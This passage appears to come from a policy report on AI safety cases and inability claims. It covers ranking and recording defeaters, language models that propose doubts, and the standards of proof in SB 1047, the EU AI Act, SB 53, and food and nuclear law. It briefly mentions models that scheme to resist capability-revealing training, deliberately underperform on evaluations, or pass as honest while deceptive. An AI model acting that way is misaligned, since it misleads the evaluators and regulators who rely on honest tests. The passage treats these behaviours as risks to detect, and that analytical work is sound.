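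These formulas also penalise thoroughness. Each extra claim with any uncertainty lowers the total, even if the developer added it to make the argument more rigorous. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result upwards by hand, but assessors may make different adjustments. Barrett and colleagues suggest that other structures, such as several independent arguments for the same claim, might give better results.

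They also leave open whether removing a doubt raises confidence above its level before anyone raised the doubt, or only restores it to that level. Eliminative argumentation depends on the answer, and Goodenough and colleagues assume that confidence ends up higher. That seems right if the doubt was plausible from the start and the developer needed new evidence to answer it, but wrong if a reviewer raised something far-fetched and the developer dismissed it in a minute.

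### Ranking the doubts

A developer with dozens of open doubts has to decide which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would start with doubts about the logic of the argument, then those that would require the largest changes to the system or the safety case if confirmed. They rank the rest with a score:

(w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) ÷ (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the investigation will confirm the doubt. Impact is how much refuting the doubt would raise confidence in the top claim, and effort is a relative estimate of the work required. The developer chooses the weights. With all weights set to one, the two doubts in their example score as follows:

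| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Executives have ignored shutdown rules under pressure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The first doubt therefore ranks highest. But the impact figures are so small that they hardly affect the scores. A doubt with zero impact and the same probability and effort as the first would score 1.25 and rank above the doubt about executives. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to check how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. Multiplying probability by impact instead of adding them would solve this problem, since a doubt with zero impact would then score zero.

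The probabilities in the table are invented, but Barrett and colleagues also tried estimating them. They assigned different expert roles to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and let them revise their estimates over up to five rounds. The method was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The estimated chance that the doubt was justified was 62 to 73 per cent for seven of the eight defeaters in the cyber template, and 19 per cent for the eighth, that a model might scheme and resist the training meant to reveal its abilities.

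Repeated runs gave similar answers, which makes the estimates reproducible but not necessarily correct. All 50 "experts" were the same model, so they probably made the same mistakes. The Metaculus questions had known outcomes, whereas nobody has yet checked whether these defeaters were justified.

### Recording doubts

An answer to a doubt can become outdated, and the people who gave it may have left by then. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues propose a standard record for each doubt. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation, and arranged them under six questions. A card for the unresolved doubt about the network might look like this:

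| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The full network may offer a route that the small one lacks |
| Why? | It has 30 more machines, and any of them may hold a usable password |
| Who? | An outside security tester raised the doubt |
| When? | During review, and again whenever someone changes the network |
| Where? | The inference from the 200 runs to the declared bound |
| How? | Run the model on the full network; until then the doubt is open |

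Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the cards on a drone and on a circuit made of DNA. The drone's safety case had assumed that several sensors would compensate for each other's errors. Filling in the card exposed this assumption and showed that it can fail, because poorly calibrated sensors can share errors and combining the sensors makes those errors worse. The team has published 12 more cards from seven safety-critical systems but hasn't yet studied whether the cards help practitioners.

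They found that many defeaters in the literature are too vague to investigate, amounting to little more than "unless it doesn't work". On a card, the author has to explain how the failure would happen and what it would affect. The doubt about passwords on the extra machines would meet that requirement, but "unless the model is better at hacking than we think" would not.

### Language models that propose doubts

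Looking for defeaters takes time and imagination, so researchers have tried using language models. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked for every reason to doubt it. They compared its answers with human analysts' lists for the equipment that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams (61 claims and 103 defeaters) and for the battery of a small drone (6 claims and 20 defeaters).

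For each system, the model fully matched more than half of the defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123, about 14 per cent. It also suggested five reasonable doubts about the drone that the analysts had overlooked. One was that dodging interference such as bird attacks, which do occur, might use up the drone's battery.

GPT-3.5 is very old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could find, but the kind of doubt it missed is more informative. It struggled with defeaters that question an unstated assumption, such as whether the collider's safety system monitors the right signal. The doubt about the small network also questions an unstated assumption, that a smaller network is easier to attack. GPT-3.5 also produced repetitive and far-fetched suggestions, which someone has to sort through. A developer could reasonably use a current model to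 make a first list of doubts, but would need people to look for unstated assumptions that the model misses.

### Incomplete lists and easy doubts

A developer can remove every doubt on the list and still have missed an important one. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing doubts replaces the question of whether the evidence supports the claim with the question of whether anyone has missed a doubt. They suggest arguing that experienced people used a systematic method, and telling decision-makers about the doubt that remains. Goodenough and colleagues reply that every safety case is open to new information, and that their method makes this explicit. This is a fair defence of using the method to organise a review, but it gives no assurance that the list is complete.

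A regulator could estimate how many doubts a search has missed by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams search separately, and one finds 20 doubts and the other 15. If 12 of these are the same, the teams have found 23 different doubts between them. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If its 15 are also 60 per cent of all the doubts that exist, there are 25 in total, about two of which neither team found. The estimate is too low if some doubts are hard for anyone to find, which is likely for unfamiliar systems.

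Counting also gives every doubt the same weight. A developer could list 50 doubts about typing errors and missing log entries, remove them all, and report 50|51 with the question about the full network still open. Leaving that question out would improve the result to 50|50. Gohar and colleagues call such tactics "defeater hacking" and accept that their cards can't prevent it.

There are better methods for weighing doubts than for choosing which doubts to list. In Assurance 2.0, a single open doubt blocks the claim, however many easy ones the developer has removed. Diemert and colleagues grade confidence with words such as "moderate" and "high". In their example of a program that sorts data, code inspection and tests justify moderate confidence that the program has no defects, and high confidence also requires a formal proof. Neither approach helps if nobody lists the important doubt.

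Barrett and colleagues rely mainly on *challengers*, people whose job is to find flaws in the safety case. The team that writes the case looks for flaws first, then specialists elsewhere in the company, then outsiders. Barrett and colleagues compare this with a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution largely cancel out. They also cite an outside review that discovered a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers not expecting the system to be safe.

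The comparison with a trial holds only if the challengers have enough access and time. Someone who sees only the finished document can ask whether the harness deleted the model's notes, but needs the logs to find out. Outsiders also need enough independence to press a doubt that would delay a release.

Assurance 2.0 can also produce false alarms, because a single unanswered doubt blocks the top claim. For an inability claim, a hostile or overcautious reviewer can always suggest another prompt or tool to test. Someone therefore has to decide which doubts are worth investigating. Requiring the challenger to describe a specific way the claim could fail, as on a defeater card, would filter out the emptiest objections.

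### Lack of validation

Several methods turn the strength of a safety case into a number, but there is little evidence that the numbers are trustworthy. Barrett and colleagues cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that the inventors of such methods usually illustrate them with an example instead of testing them in experiments or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway also showed that some methods can give implausible results, and concluded that all of them need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. In another study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of such methods, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion.

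Bloomfield and Rushby expect these criticisms not to apply to Assurance 2.0, because assessors calculate a probability only after judging the argument sound, and because the calculation is cautious. But they also say the figures mean little in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing versions of a case. A regulator should therefore not set a pass mark of, say, 95 per cent on this scale.

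Eliminative argumentation avoids some of the problem because its result isn't presented as a probability. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating-system software for safety-critical equipment, used the method for a 2018 certification and reported that it appeared to make the safety case more honest, but this is the company's opinion of its own work. A proper test would give reviewers the original safety cases for systems whose faults are now known, without telling them the outcome, and check whether those who look for defeaters find more of the real faults than those who review the cases in the usual way.

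### What a regulator could require

A regulator can use the method without trusting any score. It could require developers to publish the list of doubts they considered, including those they dismissed. *Defeater Cards* points out that rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones, and outsiders can spot a gap in a list more easily than in a finished argument. Developers could disclose details that would help an attacker to inspectors only, in confidence.

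Medical device regulation offers a partial precedent. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends a separate argument about confidence alongside the main safety case.

For each doubt it dismissed, the developer would have to give a reason, the evidence for that reason, and the background of the people who made the decision. An inspector can check a reason such as "We repaired the harness and repeated all 200 runs", but not "the team considers this unlikely". For a residual doubt, the developer would also have to state how much harm it could cause and who accepted the risk.

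Finally, the developer would have to name the events that reopen a doubt. For the network model, these could include a new harness that sharply improves its scores elsewhere, further training beyond the stated amount, a change to the simulated network, or a credible report that someone has completed the attack. Under the rule in Assurance 2.0, the claim would be unsupported from the day such an event occurred until the developer answered the doubt again. The regulator would need to decide in advance whether customers may keep using the model in the meantime.

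## The standards written into laws and bills

When a safety case leaves doubts unresolved, the regulator needs a legal rule for deciding it. Lawyers divide the burden of proof into a burden of producing evidence and a burden of persuasion, and a law can place these on different parties. The law must also set a standard of proof.

American law has a familiar series of standards, from weakest to strongest:

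| Standard | Rough meaning | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to a crime | A brief police stop |
| Probable cause | A fair probability | An arrest or a search warrant |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Ending a parent's legal rights |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Close to certainty | A criminal conviction |

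Courts seldom attach numbers to standards of proof, apart from the 50 per cent implied by "more likely than not". Suppose that "clear and convincing" means 75 per cent, and that the evidence leaves a judge 60 per cent confident that the network model cannot complete the attack. The developer loses if it has to prove the claim, and the government loses if it has to disprove it, because the judge is only 40 per cent confident that the claim is false. Whoever carries the burden of proof loses whenever the judge's confidence in the claim lies between 25 and 75 per cent. Under the "more likely than not" standard, the burden decides only exact ties, so the burden matters more as the standard rises.

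Phrases like "reasonable assurance" have no fixed rank among these standards of proof. They describe what a party has to show, and a court can still use the "more likely than not" standard to decide whether the party has shown it.

### How SB 1047 changed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, at first, models that could be expected to match their performance. The April draft, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), centered on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability. The developer also had to consider whether the model "may come close to possessing" one, allowing for "a reasonable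 margin for safety" and for later modifications.

A *hazardous capability* was the ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. These harms included mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, and equally costly crimes that the model commits by itself. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. Later modifications included new tools, further training and the removal of safeguards. A positive safety determination was therefore an inability claim that covered latent capability, but the draft did not specify how large the safety margin should be.

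The network model's declared bound is much narrower than this. A model that can rob a small simulated company may be far from causing $500 million of damage to a power grid, and the developer would need a separate argument about the larger attack. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but advised dropping the dollar figure, because testers would find it extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing.

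The draft also offered a shortcut that would have saved a lot of testing. A developer could clear a planned model if it would score lower on the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, than a model already cleared or one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". But a mistaken first clearance would have undermined every later clearance that relied on it. A model with lower general scores can also still be better at one dangerous task.

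An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the timing a "perpetual catch-22", because developers could not test a model before training it and could not train it before clearing it. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied in its analysis for legislators, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), that this misread the bill. Developers only had to determine whether they could clear the model, and the committee expected that most could not. Those developers could still train it if they protected the weights from theft, could shut the model down, followed a written safety protocol and saw no remaining unreasonable risk.

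The reply is correct. A developer with inconclusive evidence would have lost an exemption but could still have trained the model. After training, it would have tested the model and tried again to qualify for the exemption. If it still could not rule out a hazardous capability, it could have released the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

No state official had to approve the determination. The developer certified it under penalty of perjury and, for a model cleared after training, could submit the certificate up to 30 days after release. A developer that made a good-faith error before training still complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. So the developer had the burden of producing evidence, but the state's Attorney General would have had to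 go to court to punish a bad determination.

### From assurance to care

The June draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made applying for it optional. Developers now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The draft kept the margin and the allowance for later modifications.

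Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection moved to remove the exemption. In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the committee found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model before it exists, and repeated the Chamber of Commerce's objection. It also thought that a bill based on the inherent risk of very large models should not fully exempt some of them. Its amendments required every covered developer to assess the risk of "critical harm". The bill no longer relied mainly on the inability claim, since a developer could now concede a dangerous ability and argue that its safeguards kept the risk reasonable.

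The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also had doubts about later modifications. The amended bill made the original developer responsible for versions that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computation that brought a model under the bill. The committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." It pointed out that a model's behaviour can start to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, while GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion, 65 million times as many.

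In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. He defined reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the developer's situation. Developers would also record specific tests before release and would no longer have to specify them before training.

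The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Every year, they had to hire an independent auditor and assess the risk that following their own protocol would not be enough, which is close to requiring a list of residual doubts.

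The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is substantial because it shifts the focus from the model to the developer's conduct. The developer that ran its model 200 times on a small network, but never on the full one, would probably have failed to support its claim under "reasonably exclude", because it left open what the model could do on the full network. Under "reasonable assurance", it might have argued, though not very convincingly, that this doubt was minor. Under "reasonable care", a court would ask whether a careful developer would have run the larger test. If other careful developers also used small networks, this one might meet the standard even if its model turned out to be able to complete the attack.

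Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that "reasonable assurance" probably demanded more confidence than "reasonable care", which had centuries of legal precedent. Changing the standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care therefore probably made it less rigorous about safety, but clearer in law.

### The objection that the bill demanded the impossible

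Opponents of the bill claimed that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. In a letter, researchers at Caltech called this "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed that such a guarantee would be virtually impossible, but noted that when the letter was written, the bill already included a statement that full certainty was not required. The Brookings commentary suggests that this misreading was part of the reason the assurance standard was removed.

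That answers the objection as the opponents put it, but a weaker version still holds. Testers struggle to bring out everything a model can do, as Brookings also says, and before training they have no model to test. Even reasonable assurance may therefore be unattainable for a large general-purpose model. Under the early drafts, though, this would have meant safeguards rather than a ban.

Some critics also warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Perjury in California requires someone to state as true something they know is false, so an honest forecast that turned out wrong would not have been perjury. Wiener still removed the perjury provision.

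He also limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent risk. Brookings, which thought this change greatly weakened the bill, reports that Anthropic had asked for it. Calvin adds that a court could still issue an injunction against a wrongful act that threatened irreparable injury. Even so, a developer that tested carelessly would have paid no civil penalty if no harm or imminent risk resulted.

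Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. The message does not mention the standard of proof, so the veto is poor evidence that the standard was unworkable.

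### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses *systemic risk*, meaning roughly that it could do serious harm across the EU. A developer can try to rebut this presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. If the European Commission finds the arguments too weak, the developer must still meet the extra duties for such models. This resembles SB 1047's exemption, except that a public authority decides.

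Those duties include evaluating the model with state-of-the-art methods, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Companies can sign the accompanying Code of Practice, which is more detailed, to help show compliance. Under its fourth commitment, as summarised by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories set criteria for acceptable systemic risk, determine whether their model meets them, and use the result to decide whether to proceed with development, release or use.

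The criteria are usually measurable levels of capability. Signatories must add a safety margin for what the assessment may have missed, such as later improvements in the model, weak elicitation, or circumvented safeguards. The code gives developers factors to consider when choosing the margin, but no formula. METR (2025) includes "appropriate safety margins" in a template for company frameworks based on the code. Elicitation must be at least state of the art and should reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms.

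Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can show that systemic risk is "conclusively ruled out". This is the strongest phrase in the code, but it only determines when a developer may use less advanced methods. A developer does not have to meet that standard to release a model.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company that breaches them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

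Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she added that such models are becoming harder to assess and that the Commission had sent the companies guidance on how outsiders should evaluate them. That guidance may determine the standard of evidence more than the Act's wording does.

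During the debate in September 2026 over slowing AI development, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that companies must prove that people can use their services safely. Dünya's *AB'den yapay zeka şirketlerine net mesaj* also reports that he said the EU's cybersecurity agency has access to most of the leading models and tests them. Regnier placed the burden of proof on companies but did not say how strong the proof must be. The Act demands less than he did, because it lets a developer release a general-purpose model without prior approval. To demand further safeguards after evaluating a model, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern", which shifts part of the burden to the regulator.

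### State transparency laws and Anthropic's draft

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

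SB 53 does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. A developer whose framework required only 20 runs on the small network could comply by doing them and publishing a summary. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that published a bound claim about such a risk while hiding a successful attack could be liable for the statement, even though the law never required it to prove the claim.

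Illinois has also passed a law that relies on audits. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, or judge whether those tests support the developer's safety claims. SB 1047's auditors would mainly have checked whether the tests were run, since they were to assess compliance and internal controls. As of late 2026, it is unconfirmed how far the Illinois law requires auditors to judge the safety claims.

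Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 requires the government to persuade a judge that a danger is imminent, so inconclusive evidence would favour the developer. Latent capabilities would be especially difficult to address, because the danger from an ability that nobody has yet brought out may not look imminent. The government would also need access to evidence that the developer holds, such as the weights and the full test logs. Courts often require the state to justify an emergency order, so this is a familiar rule for deciding whether to stop a particular activity. It would not test whether a bound claim is true, since a judge could refuse an order while thinking the claim probably false. Whether the government should carry the burden of proof depends on who should bear the risk when the evidence is uncertain.

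### Older wordings for food and reactors

American food law has required evidence for a similar negative claim since 1958. A company that wants to use a new food additive must show that the additive is safe, which regulations define as "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that it is not harmful in its intended use. The same regulations state that science cannot establish complete harmlessness.

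In practice, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted chemical analyses, estimates of how much people will eat, and feeding studies in animals. Toxicologists find the highest dose that does no observable harm and usually divide it by 100. One factor of ten allows for differences between animals and people, and the other for differences among people. If rats tolerate 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 5. AI testers have no margin as settled as this, and they can't assume that harm rises steadily with a dose. Companies have also long been able to decide for themselves that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" and skip the approval process, a weakness in the food law that resembles SB 1047's self-certification.

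The *Delaney clause*, part of the same 1958 law, is much stricter. It bars any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In the 1980s the FDA tried to allow two dyes despite a matching clause for colourings. It put the lifetime cancer risk from one dye at no more than one in 19 billion. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the law allowed no exception. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and required a reasonable certainty of no harm instead.

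The zero-tolerance ban applied only once somebody had found that a substance caused cancer. It did not require proof of zero risk, so a poorly tested substance could escape it. An AI law that banned any model seen to complete the network attack would have the same flaw. It would punish the developer with the best elicitation team, unless it also set how thoroughly every developer had to test.

US nuclear law uses "reasonable assurance", a phrase that also appeared in an earlier version of SB 1047. An applicant for an operating licence must give reasonable assurance that running the reactor will not endanger public health and safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has accepted as evidence analyses of specified accidents, backup safety systems, quality records, inspections, start-up tests and, later, calculations of accident probabilities. In a 2009 decision on the Oyster Creek plant in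 New Jersey, it refused to equate reasonable assurance with 95 per cent confidence or any other percentage. It relied on technical judgement and on compliance with its detailed rules. AI regulators have few such rules, so if they adopted the phrase, they would lack most of what gives it meaning in nuclear law.

Nuclear licensing also suggests a way around the catch-22. Regulators have traditionally issued one permit for construction and another for operation, and the first can leave some safety questions open if the applicant has a programme for resolving them. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in 1961 in a case about the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. A similar AI law could require containment and a test plan before training, and evidence about the finished model before release. The comparison is imperfect because a reactor's designers can calculate much of its behaviour in advance,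 while a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. Regulators can also be wrong at the second stage. Fermi 1 received its operating licence and then partly melted in 1966, when a metal plate that its designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant.

### Who must show what

| Rule | Who must show what | To whom | When | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | Developer: the model neither has a hazardous capability nor comes close | State division, by certificate | Before training, or after testing the trained model | "Reasonably exclude the possibility"; otherwise safeguards apply |
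| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Developer: the same, if it wants the exemption | State division, by certificate | Before training, or after testing the trained model | Reasonable assurance, short of practical certainty |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Developer: it took care to avoid unreasonable risk | Auditor and Attorney General | Protocol before training, tests before release | Reasonable care |
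| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer: systemic risks are acceptable under criteria it has justified | European Commission | During development and after release | State-of-the-art methods and a safety margin, with no fixed probability |
| SB 53 | Large developer: it has published and followed its framework | The public and the state | At release, and after incidents | No set level of safety, but statements must not mislead |
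| Anthropic's draft bill | Government: there is an imminent danger | A judge | Once the danger is imminent | Enough to persuade the judge |
| Food additives | Company: the additive is not harmful in its intended use | FDA | Before sale | Reasonable certainty |
| Delaney clause | Nobody has to show safety from cancer separately; a finding of cancer bars the additive | FDA | Before or after approval | Any such finding, however small the risk |
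| Nuclear licensing | Applicant: the reactor will not endanger the public | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Before construction, then before operation | Reasonable assurance, with no fixed percentage |

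## Who should bear the cost of uncertainty

A regulator often has to decide before anyone has resolved the doubts about a bound claim. Let q be the chance that the claim is false, L the loss if it is, and G the gain from releasing the model now. On average, release pays only if

qL < G

so q has to be below G ÷ L. In the network example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model can complete such attacks, that criminals would then use it to do $2 billion of damage, and that release would bring $60 million of benefits. The expected loss is $100 million, so the regulator should refuse, even though the claim is 95 per cent likely to be true. The break-even chance is 3 per cent.

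Suppose the developer keeps the whole $60 million but pays only a tenth of the damage, because most victims can't trace the attack to its model. Its expected loss is then $10 million, and it would profit from release at any q below 30 per cent. If q is between 3 and 30 per cent, the developer gains from a release that does more harm than good overall.

Further testing can reduce q. Suppose a test on the full network costs $5 million and delays release long enough to cut the gain to $50 million. It exposes four out of five models that can complete the attack, and never fails a model that can't. The model then has a 96 per cent chance of passing, and a pass lowers q to about 1 per cent. The expected result for everyone together, in millions of dollars, is

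0.96 × 50 − 0.01 × 2,000 − 5 = 23

| Choice | Everyone together | Developer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −$40 million | +$50 million |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Test, and release only after a pass | +$23 million | +$41 million |

Testing is the best choice for everyone as a group, but the developer would make $9 million more by skipping it. Testing also has to stop at some point. A second round with the same cost and delay would add only about $1 million, even if it caught four fifths of what the first round missed.

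For much larger losses, even the best test may not be good enough. If the loss were $10 trillion and the gain still $60 million, q would have to be below six in a million. The chance of a flaw in the developer's argument is probably higher than that.

### Reasons to put the burden on developers

*Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that a lack of clear evidence of danger should not be enough to release a high-risk AI system. A regulator would set acceptable risk levels, and developers would have to show that they stay below them. The paper's examples include one in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These figures are illustrations and have no time period attached, so it is unclear whether they apply to a year or to a model's whole life.

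The burden of uncertainty should fall on the developer partly because it has the weights, the training records and the staff who know the model best. If unclear evidence allowed release, the developer would have little reason to run a test that might clear up the doubt, or to keep good records.

The developer also creates the risk and expects to profit from it, while the companies that a hacking model might rob have no say. Aguirre adds that if people wait until a system is demonstrably safe, almost everyone will still get the benefits, whereas a large enough catastrophe from rushing can't be undone or compensated. He would also rather decide before development, because once a company has spent a fortune on a system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it.

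The argument is weaker if the required evidence doesn't exist. *Affirmative safety* suggests that developers could show that they understand their models' internal reasoning, and it proposes testing whether they can tell deceptive models from honest ones that give identical outputs. But it acknowledges that research on the inner workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Requiring such evidence would in effect have banned these systems, as would requiring mathematical proof.

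### What precaution can cost

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) criticises the strong form of precaution, which requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He objects mainly that regulation carries risks too, so the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may increase the use of coal. He also says that the principle seems to impose a burden of proof "that cannot be met".

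In one of his examples, a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year. It might have saved more than 100 lives a year or as few as five, so each life saved could have cost from about $2 million to $40 million. The expense might also have closed some local water companies and left people with private wells that contained even more arsenic. Blocking the network model could likewise leave companies less safe if they would have used it to find and fix their own weaknesses.

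Delay can also lead to deaths. Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer without the most advanced AI, and counts this as a real loss. About 60 million people die each year, so if a system would have prevented one death in a hundred, delaying it by a year would mean 600,000 more deaths. He thinks less powerful AI tools could provide almost all the same benefits. If so, the relevant G is only the extra gain from the more dangerous system, which may be much smaller.

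Heavy requirements can also protect established companies, because a start-up may be unable to afford a full safety case. Aguirre's proposed exemption for small systems would not help a start-up that wants to build a large one.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) notes that interest groups in the AI debate promote both principles. Neither principle determines how large q, L and G are. Sunstein finds weaker forms of precaution sensible and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. A regulator could likewise respond to a small doubt about an inability claim with a further test, and to a large doubt with a refusal.

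An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, defends stricter precaution for AI. It recommends *maximin*, choosing the policy with the best worst case, when a new technology poses a more than trivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. This avoids inventing a value for q. But maximin favours a ban whether it would cost $60 million or $60 trillion, as long as the catastrophe would be worse. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule worked best where, among other things, people care little about what they give up by following it. That may be true of a slightly better chatbot, but hardly of AI as a whole. A ban can also have a catastrophic worst case, for example if a less careful developer elsewhere builds the system first.

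### Two kinds of error in drug approval

Drug companies in the United States must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Delaying a useful drug is the opposite error, and it is harder to see because patients who die waiting for the drug seldom know that it could have saved them. Critics of the FDA call this delay the *drug lag*.

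In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees that paid for faster reviews. Economists later estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn cost at most about 56,000 years of life, which they considered an extreme upper limit because they had attributed every withdrawal to the new system.

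Even that limit may be too low. It included 1,349 deaths from the painkiller Vioxx, a figure based on the FDA's database of reported side effects. Another estimate, based on patient records, implies between 38,720 and 61,600 deaths. If each of these people lost only five years of life, the total for Vioxx alone is between 194,000 and 308,000 years, about as much as the faster reviews saved. This doesn't show that the reform did more harm than good, because the FDA might have approved Vioxx under the old system too. But the comparison is very uncertain even for products that millions of people have taken, and AI regulators have far less data.

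Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how much risk of a false approval the agency should accept. The usual limit is a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They weighed the cost of each error using American data on the burden of disease, and looked for the limit with the lowest expected cost:

| Disease | Usual limit | Limit with the lowest expected cost |
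|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.5% | 23.9% to 27.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 2.5% | 1.2% to 1.5% |

The limit is much higher for pancreatic cancer because the disease is usually fatal and, by Isakov and colleagues' account, had no existing therapy. Patients therefore lose a great deal if the FDA rejects a drug that works. This is a good argument against a single standard of proof for all bound claims. A model that might find new treatments and could do little damage deserves a more lenient standard than one that might attack power grids. But a patient who takes an unproven cancer drug accepts a risk in the hope of getting better, whereas a false inability claim mostly harms people who gain nothing from the model.

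### Ways of sharing the cost

Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any responsible company, and the companies would divide it among themselves. Under a *safe harbour*, a developer would face ordinary fault-based liability instead if an agency or accredited auditor approved its safety case. The case might show that the system is narrow, or passive even after modest modification.

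In the network example, full liability would lower the developer's break-even chance from 30 per cent to 3 per cent, which is the right level when everyone's gains and losses are counted. But this works only if the developer can pay. A developer with $500 million can't lose more than that, so its break-even chance would rise to 12 per cent. Full liability can also make a developer too cautious. If customers get four fifths of the $60 million gain and the developer only $12 million, it would hold the model back whenever q exceeded 0.6 per cent.

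The safe harbour can also hurt victims. If an auditor approves a careful safety case that turns out to be wrong, they again have to prove fault and may have to bear the loss themselves. For very large losses, Aguirre concedes that liability is the wrong tool and wants regulation that prevents the harm. Lawsuits take years, and after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue.

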